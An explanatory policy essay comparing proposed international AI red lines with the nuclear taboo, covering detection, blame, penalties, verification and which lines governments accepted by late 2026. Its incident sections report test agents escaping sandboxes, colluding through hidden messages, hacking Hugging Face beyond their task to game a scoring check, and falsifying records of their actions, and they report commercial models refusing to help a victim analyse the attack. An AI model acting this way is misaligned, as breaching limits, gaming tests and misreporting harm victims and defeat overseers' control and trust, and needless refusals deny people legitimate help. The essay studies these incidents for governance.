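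This risk is smallest when a red line forbids an act or purpose that hardly anyone defends. A ban on using AI to make a biological weapon would cast little suspicion on a vaccine laboratory, but a ban on AI systems that can analyse dangerous viruses might cast more. The treaty plan that the Global Call's organisers published has no procedure for lifting a prohibition that turns out to be a mistake.

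## Detection, blame and penalty when a line is crossed

A limit on AI restrains developers only if somebody can detect a breach, work out who is responsible and penalize them. An identifiable violator, the memory of a catastrophe, severe consequences and a long record of restraint all help enforce the nuclear taboo. The proposed AI red lines have much less of each, as became clear when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

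### What a nuclear attack makes obvious

A nuclear attack on a city would be obvious at once. There would be few suspects, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and satellites can detect where a missile was launched. The victim or its allies might retaliate, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki show how destructive that could be. Detection, blame and retaliation could all happen without a treaty or inspectorate.

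It can be hard to tell who is to blame. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean far south of Africa. Many experts suspected Israel, perhaps with South African help, but neither country admitted a test, and a White House panel doubted that there had been one. A bomb that terrorists smuggled into a port might also be hard to trace, but people would at least agree that an attack had happened.

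Specialists disagree about whether nuclear retaliation would preserve or destroy the taboo. Some think it might preserve the taboo, because a government that used the bomb and suffered nothing comparable would have shown that the taboo has no force. Others distinguish the taboo from deterrence. They argue that a reprisal might make governments afraid to strike first again, but would also confirm that nuclear weapons have a proper use. They think other states should instead punish the offender by diplomatic, economic and conventional military means.

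A reprisal would not break the taboo, but the case against reprisal seems stronger. After a reprisal there would be two recent examples of nuclear use, and many governments would have approved of the second. But a country under nuclear attack may not care about preserving a norm if conventional weapons cannot stop the attacker.

For several of the AI lines, a government could not threaten retaliation in kind without crossing the line itself. For example, a government that kept an AI system able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, in order to punish others, would already be breaching the Beijing line. Penalties would have to come through other means, such as courts or trade.

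### Nine days to find the attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. The tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for help with the test.

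The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and they let the test continue | On-call staff, in part |
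| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down | Security staff, who did not grasp the importance of the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | Hugging Face knew that an AI system was behind it, but not which one |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe | Neither company |
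| 20 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted its involvement publicly | Everyone |

OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. This is fast for a cyberattack, but it depended on the honesty of the company responsible. On 19 July an alert about different activity had led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own network. They found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them. A dishonest developer could have deleted the files and said nothing, though Hugging Face might still have identified OpenAI eventually, because it had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation.

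An attacker using a downloaded model would have been even harder to find. Hugging Face could not tell at first whether the agents ran on a commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run privately. If the model was open-weight, there might have been no company to contact.

Rules against AI hacking also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse its record of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from a criminal planning one. It used an open-weight Chinese model instead. If governments enforced a strict line on AI hacking abilities, victims might lose a tool they need to find out who crossed it.

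OpenAI's staff had the earliest chance to prevent the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The team that saw unauthorised messages in May did not convey their significance to the people who handled the failure in July. People can therefore see a breach of an AI red line without recognising it as one.

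### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour: two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on ways to control them. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but took part anyway.

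Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The attack did not improve their scores. The agents were trying to get around a check that was not in OpenAI's version of the scoring program.

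The companies and investigators do not quite agree on the agents' motive. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its involvement, it said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that were looking for something else.

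The investigation was more independent than an internal review, but OpenAI controlled much of it. The researchers had six days on the company's premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, left its own response to the incident outside their remit, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

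They also admit that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although only on a small scale. The Beijing line on deception covers only systems that "consistently" mislead their designers, so these falsifications probably don't cross it. But an inspector who relies on a system's own records would need some way to check them.

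### Whether the attack crossed a line

The Beijing line on cyberattacks covers autonomous attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This attack was autonomous, since Hugging Face found that AI had run it from beginning to end and OpenAI says no human directed it. It is much less clear whether the harm was serious enough. The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private collections of code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for the losses.

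This attack probably did not cross the line if only a costly attack counts, but it probably did if the ability to carry one out is enough. Agents that can take over a company's servers while looking for hints could presumably have done expensive damage with a different aim. The attack is better evidence of that ability than the laboratory trials of self-replication, because the victim was a real company defending itself. But under the ability test, the line was crossed before the attack, and nobody can say when.

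It is also unclear which "AI system" crossed the line. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached some goals that none could have reached alone. A test might have shown one agent to be safely below the line while 700 together were well past it. The Beijing signatories wrote about the abilities of a system but did not say how many agents make up a single system.

No government or company seems to have treated the July 2026 attack as crossing a red line. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which implies that the serious harm is still to come.

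### Who did it

OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of agents trying to pass a test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says it was "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Both could be right, since nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, but people there chose to resume the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

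The nuclear taboo is a rule for leaders deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon. Dean Rusk's fear of bearing the mark of Cain makes sense for someone who might order its use, but it is less likely to restrain an engineer who restarts a test and expects the barriers to work. A norm covering this engineer would have to specify what precautions to take, and people would then argue about whether the precautions had been reasonable.

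There are also more possible culprits. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. They argue that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. A nuclear power station can run without the steps unique to making bombs, whereas the same AI system can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. It is hard to hide moving a reactor or a warhead across a border, but anyone can copy a released model and cheaply remove its safeguards.

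These objections are strong against copying nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to stop a technology from spreading, but weaker against a norm on use. Klyman and Piliero recommend limiting what states do with AI instead of trying to restrict the technology itself, which is much how the nuclear taboo works. Their objections apply most to the Beijing lines that forbid an ability, and least to lines such as the one on nuclear launch.

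### What followed

OpenAI imposed the quickest penalties on itself. It blocked the test on 20 July, stopped all training and use of the research prototype by 25 July, and delayed the training of newer models. These steps probably set the company back more than anything a government has done so far, but OpenAI also chose when to end them.

American authorities took longer to act. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, by Duball, describes a subpoena from California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a wider inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to impose civil penalties.

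If California wins its suit against the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company, each would owe $2,500 per violation. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the two would owe $400,000 together. The court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, and an order to change the company's testing might matter more than the money. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The court has not yet tested the state's claims.

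OpenAI is right that others have had similar failures. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta also found their systems had hacked into places they should not have been. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents support OpenAI's case that it is not unusually careless, but they also make it harder to believe that the industry is observing any line.

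In June, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal that holds data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but did not reach individuals' medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Australian officials learned of the breaches almost three months later. The prime minister called them "obviously unacceptable", and OpenAI apologised and promised to work with Australia. Australia dealt mainly with the company, whereas it would probably have blamed a foreign government if that government's intelligence service had done the same thing.

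Another failure came on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to California's complaint, an agent got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people stopped it. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

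No country appears to have imposed sanctions on OpenAI or the United States over any of these incidents. That is understandable, since nobody died and no treaty forbids what happened. But on this evidence, a government thinking of tolerating dangerous AI tests would have little reason to fear how other countries would react.

### Inspectors, registers and chips

Supporters of red lines know that AI breaches are harder to detect and punish than nuclear ones, and they have proposed institutions to make up for this. The Global Call's organisers, for example, favour inspections modelled on the IAEA's. IAEA inspectors can measure a state's nuclear material and compare the amount with what the state has declared. AI inspectors would have no comparable material to measure. In July, they would have needed access to OpenAI's test records while the agents were active.

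Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has started a pilot programme that lets METR, Apollo Research and two other outside groups examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo may look only at models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material. An inspectorate that could visit without the company's agreement would be much stronger, but it would still need staff able to recognise a breach, and OpenAI's own employees sometimes failed to do so.

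The Beijing scientists wanted governments to start registering large models immediately, which would mostly help assign blame. A register of the models capable of such an attack would have given Hugging Face a list of possible sources, but it would not have revealed what the agents were doing. It would also lose much of its value once a model on the list was free to download.

The most detailed verification scheme is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI development short of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction.

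Their treaty would measure the computing used to train a model. Training that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller training runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Anyone who owned more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spying, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

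Counting chips is the closest thing in AI to counting uranium, because frontier training needs thousands of chips that few factories can make. McNamara (2024) draws the same parallel in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anybody.

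The draft therefore also bans research that would make such training more efficient. It presents this ban as undesirable but unavoidable. It predicts that enforcement would be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. Enforcement of this ban is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a researcher can have an idea at home and a government that wanted to cheat would not encourage its scientists to talk to inspectors.

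The treaty would have made the July attack very unlikely if it had been in force when OpenAI trained the models, since training them almost certainly took more computing than the limit allows. If governments adopted it now, it would do less to prevent such attacks. The agents were finished or nearly finished models undergoing a test, and under the draft, inspectors would mainly check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive measures.

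The draft's penalties begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project. These penalties avoid the problem of nuclear reprisal, because nobody would have to build a superintelligence to punish someone else for building one. They could still lead to war, particularly if the offender were one of the two countries in charge. The researchers concede that neither government yet has the political will for such an agreement.

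### Markets and courts

The Beijing scientists proposed excluding countries with lax rules from global markets. After the July attack, that penalty would have hurt bystanders as well as those responsible. American rules had not prevented the attack, so every American AI company, including New York-based Hugging Face, might have lost its foreign customers, and those customers would have suffered too. A penalty that hurts so many bystanders is hard to threaten convincingly, although governments might accept that harm after a much worse attack.

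Liability can be aimed more precisely, and it does not require governments to agree on a red line first. Bonta is relying on consumer and nuisance law that applies to any business. But a company that expects to earn more from breaking the law than it would be fined may decide to pay the fine. Liability could also discourage disclosure. California says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control while admitting to more than 80 in its answers to the state, and a company that expects lawsuits may report even less. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar worry, that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, affected some of their judgements about how to present their findings.

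Klyman and Piliero suggest making states responsible for their companies, as the Outer Space Treaty does. Australia could then have demanded an explanation from the US government as well as an apology from the company in San Francisco. Governments could blame one another instead of dozens of firms, so the AI red lines would apply to a small group of identifiable actors, more like the nuclear taboo. State responsibility would work less well for open models, because the country where a model was trained might have no connection with the person who misused it.

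### Whether there is time

The lack of penalties for the Hugging Face attack doesn't show that a norm against such attacks will never form. The nuclear taboo formed over decades, though any ban on nuclear weapons would have had similar weaknesses in 1950. The strongest power opposed a ban, there was no inspectorate, and nuclear weapons had gone unused for only five years.

Advocates of early binding rules reply that there isn't time to wait decades for them on AI. McNamara points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came about 25 years after the bomb, and the same interval after the Beijing meeting would end in 2049. Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder every year as chips spread and training gets cheaper. AI campaigners may therefore have less time than the anti-nuclear movement had.

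The nuclear taboo also required restraint from only a few leaders, on rare occasions. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the July attack, and any of them might have broken out. Even a very careful industry would have trouble preventing every breakout under those conditions.

The reply about time is persuasive if AI is as dangerous and fast-moving as those who make it believe. McNamara notes that some experts see little hard evidence of a threat to human existence. Public opinion can also change faster than treaties, as it did after the hydrogen-bomb tests of 1954. But fallout from those tests reached people's kitchens, whereas the Hugging Face attack didn't affect most people. Two readers of the company's announcement compared the attack to *Terminator* films. For now, people's images of an AI disaster come from films because there has been no event like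 Hiroshima to supply them.

Some of what is missing could be fixed fairly soon. METR wants AI companies to log their incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. The public knows that no nuclear weapon has been used in war since Nagasaki, but if California's figures are correct, it knew about no more than a third of the times OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

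## Whether governments have accepted any of the lines

Governments can accept a red line by making it binding law or, more weakly, by endorsing it in a political statement that no court will enforce. By the end of November 2026, they had accepted several of the proposed lines in one of these ways. The binding laws mostly concern what people do with AI. Governments had done very little about the AI abilities that most worried the Beijing scientists, such as carrying out cyberattacks or designing weapons.

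### Human control of nuclear launch

The line on nuclear launch has the most powerful supporters. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary repeated the point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

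The understanding consists of one sentence in the summaries of the two leaders' meeting. Neither leader promised to accept inspections, and the other seven nuclear states took no part. The understanding is also narrower than the Global Call's line, which would keep AI out of critical command-and-control decisions as well.

The promise required little of either government. Sullivan said that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, and he called human control a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The promise may still be useful, because governments can probably make it only before their armed forces come to rely on AI control, and a later president who wanted to automate a launch would have to explain why the promise no longer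 held.

Donald Trump, the next American president, seems to have kept to the understanding and perhaps widened it. After he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview. In the first, humans are involved in "any military decisions", and in the second, "no major military operation" starts without a human. A drone that picked its own target during a battle would violate the first version but not the second, as long as a person had ordered the attack. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who presses a button whenever a screen turns green is involved in the decision but doesn't control it.

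The 2026 agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

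The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that on 19 November the two leaders and Vladimir Putin also signed a joint declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces this sentence to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed on it 41 years earlier. The declaration's other main points concern fuel supplies, international courts and reform of the UN. A sentence on AI and nuclear launch would have fitted easily, though Russia had not been part of the 2024 understanding and may not have wanted one. Such a sentence would still have been only a political statement, because Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

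### What domestic law forbids

The largest body of binding prohibitions is in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, identify eight prohibitions on surveillance in the article. These cover scraping images of faces, using biometric data to sort people by political opinion, and identifying people remotely in real time. Article 5 also bans social scoring and some manipulative techniques. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment adds bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

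The EU has turned several of the Global Call's red lines on how AI is used into law, at least in part. But about 90 percent of the EU prohibitions in the study are conditional. Police may use real-time face recognition for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person. The Act also exempts systems that companies sell exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so an intelligence agency can use a system that would otherwise be illegal.

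Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including Kenya, Brazil, Japan and the EU, which they call middle powers. They read laws, guidance, strategies and unfinished bills published by 30 July 2026, and recorded each relevant provision as well as where a thorough search had found none. They counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 an ability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on abilities (about five).

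Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Schwab and colleagues conclude that negotiators would struggle to find national practice to build on in the areas where harm could be worst. They found the most prohibitions in areas where these could be added to existing criminal or online-safety law.

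The count makes governments look more permissive than they are, because releasing nerve gas and breaking into a hospital's computers are crimes almost everywhere, with or without AI. Governments have not yet barred developers from making models that can help with these crimes. The study also leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and defence and national security, where some rules are secret. It is a draft, and AI models helped to extract much of the data. One of its five researchers works at The Future Society, which helped launch the Global Call, and the study, like that campaign, calls for urgent international agreement.

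Where governments do address loss of control over AI, they forbid different things:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.
- The EU's code of practice tells developers who sign it not to proceed when the risks are unacceptable.
- New South Wales, an Australian state, sets limits on self-replication and requires a switch that can stop a system immediately.

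Each of these rules has a different trigger. The New South Wales framework comes closest to the Beijing list because it also includes checks for deception or self-preservation. A circular makes the framework mandatory for the state's own agencies, so it governs which systems they may use but does not stop a company in California from building one that copies itself.

Many of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce, because 56 percent don't specify who should notice a breach. The proportion is higher among absolute bans, where 27 of 39 name no method of detection. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, whereas conditional bans tend to be in regulatory systems that already have supervisors. Relying on complaints works reasonably well for burglary, because the victim knows that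 something is missing, but it would not work for a ban on a dangerous ability, which has no victim until somebody uses it.

Anton Leicht argues that middle powers cannot constrain frontier developers through domestic regulation and should concentrate on how people deploy AI. Schwab and colleagues set out to test this argument, and their study supports him on what governments have done so far. It doesn't rule out that middle powers could do more, since the EU already imposes binding duties on foreign developers who want to sell there.

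### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for longer than any of the other lines. In an interview on the podcast *Global Dispatches*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the debate to a 2013 report by a UN human rights expert. Talks began the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

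An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person decides whether to fire. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. The talks are about adding rules specific to these weapons.

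In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva for five days to decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. Early on 21 November the members instead agreed to spend two more years on an instrument and to have a group of government experts recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" and insisting that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

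The members agreed to the "elaboration" of an instrument because several countries had rejected the word "negotiation", according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). The final text does not mention a binding instrument.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Russia used this power to prevent formal sessions for much of the week because it objected to the presence of observers, including the EU. A Brazilian diplomat complained that others were "hiding behind Russia". Two EU diplomats told reporters that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States had also resisted binding rules.

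Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a treaty can stay quiet as long as another government is willing to block it. The rule also gives a bargaining advantage to whoever minds failure least. Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Ireland had joined Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a binding treaty, but softened their positions in the final hours. The Brazilian diplomat attributed this to fear of leaving with nothing. The opponents could accept that outcome, so they had less reason to compromise.

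The same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995 under the same consensus rule, so the rule cannot fully explain the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons. Major powers could give up blinding lasers without losing much. Autonomous weapons are more useful to them, since a drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link. That military value made a few powerful governments reluctant to accept a ban, and the consensus rule allowed them to block it for everyone.

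Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single country could stop it from starting treaty talks. Governments frustrated with the convention's weak rules on anti-personnel mines negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside it in the 1990s. But the 163 states are less united than they appear, because some probably voted for "an instrument" without wanting it to bind them, and at least 35 do not belong to the convention.

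A treaty without the major military powers would leave out many of the countries that build autonomous weapons. Tannenwald's account of the nuclear taboo gives some reason to want one anyway, because states without nuclear weapons helped to form that taboo over American opposition. But no government used nuclear weapons while the taboo was forming, whereas Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, says armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine and Gaza. Pakistan's defence minister told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. Public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular strike, so a government that refrained from using these weapons would have trouble proving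 it.

Even the campaigners do not want a total ban. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people, and the Red Cross would also prohibit unpredictable ones. Both would restrict the rest. Governments may be closer to agreement on the substance than the outcome suggests, because their experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. The experts had not settled its legal status, and after twelve years governments still disagree about whether the rules should be binding.

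### From Delhi to Bridgetown

The Global Call's organisers had hoped that a summit in Delhi in February 2026 would endorse some first red lines. American policy made this unlikely. Two days after the campaign's launch in September 2025, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many other speakers in the debate wanted formal limits on military AI. The Delhi summit appears to have produced no red lines, and Trump has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

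The Trump administration is open to some limits, however. It said publicly that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and it has agreed with China to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It seems to object mainly to international bodies with authority over American companies, so it would find an agreement with China easier to accept than the treaty and inspectorate the campaign wants.

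The organisers had also hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, would agree on a fuller set of lines. It does not appear to have done so. In November, Guterres looked back on the meeting and stressed that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion of AI governance.

Many of those countries have different worries. Dwan, who helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, remembers some developing countries asking whether "safety" was a way to keep AI from them. They feared another nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She thinks governments have since moved closer together on safety. Even so, the organisers of the Global Call cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a success, while some governments evidently remember it as a bargain that let five states keep nuclear weapons and required everyone else to go without. A red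 line against an AI ability could look like the same bargain if it were adopted after American and Chinese companies already had that ability, whereas a line against a use of AI would apply to all countries equally.

By November two groups of governments had issued their own calls. Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier AI models had the support of 32 states and the European Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. This is probably the declaration on keeping AI under human control that the Global Call's organisers had welcomed in September. The other, the Paris Call for AI Security, came out of a summit hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, counted 17 states and 10 AI developers as supporters. A few days later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government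 and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. One more of each may have signed in between.

In their reported remarks, neither Gill nor Macron named a use or an ability that either call would forbid. A developer can agree that AI should be under control and still build almost anything, as long as it claims to control what it builds. Macron did argue that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell their products, but so far this is only his suggestion. The Beijing scientists proposed a similar penalty, and a rule of this kind would give the principles real force if a large market adopted it.

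The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies at the White House on 29 September does not seem to forbid anything either. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* calls it mainly self-regulation. A company could meet all these commitments and still develop a model that copies itself, if its controls and auditor allowed it.

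Four days earlier the White House had announced a dialogue with China on AI and an agreement to establish the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' descriptions, which match closely except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The planned channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline helps governments avoid a war caused by misunderstanding, but it doesn't prohibit either side from doing anything.

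The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could still help define a red line, because the two governments have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several experts on where they might set that threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both governments would first need laws requiring companies to report such incidents to them. If the two countries agreed on a list, they would have named some things that neither wants AI to do, and forbidding those things would be a small further step. Even that may be too much, since Chris McGuire of the Council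 on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear.

Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted the last big meeting of the year, the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, on 23 November. They called on governments to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, and Guterres asked for it within a year. According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, the framework would include coordinated testing, minimum requirements for transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. Gill had said beforehand that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that the summit would not negotiate an outcome or discuss military uses. A framework of this kind contains thresholds and disclosure at most, and no red lines.

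Mottley came closest to accepting one of the lines. She thinks buyers' ability to switch AI off must be "a condition of purchase" (translated from Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*). This resembles the Global Call's principle that nobody should build a system people cannot stop, but she would put it into contracts, which even a small country can do without waiting for a treaty. A company might refuse to sell to Barbados on those terms, but it would find it harder to refuse if many small countries asked for the same clause.

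It is unclear who will join the Bridgetown appeal. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing and reported that neither had supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and can only advise his successor to continue.

### The end-2026 deadline

Governments have not met the Global Call's demand for an enforceable agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. With a month to go, they had not begun to negotiate one. The organisers' timetable required only a first step towards negotiations by then, and the October resolution on autonomous weapons comes closest to that. The resolution covers only one of the lines, which governments had been discussing for eleven years before the campaign began.

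The table shows how far governments have accepted each line. It excludes domestic law in the United States and China. "None" means that neither the middle-power study nor the diplomacy described above provides a clear example.

| Proposed line | Binding rule | Political statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | None | United States and China, 2024 |
| AI-generated sexual abuse images of children | EU ban from December 2026 | Not needed in the EU |
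| Undisclosed impersonation of a human | EU duty to disclose, rather than a ban | Emirati guideline |
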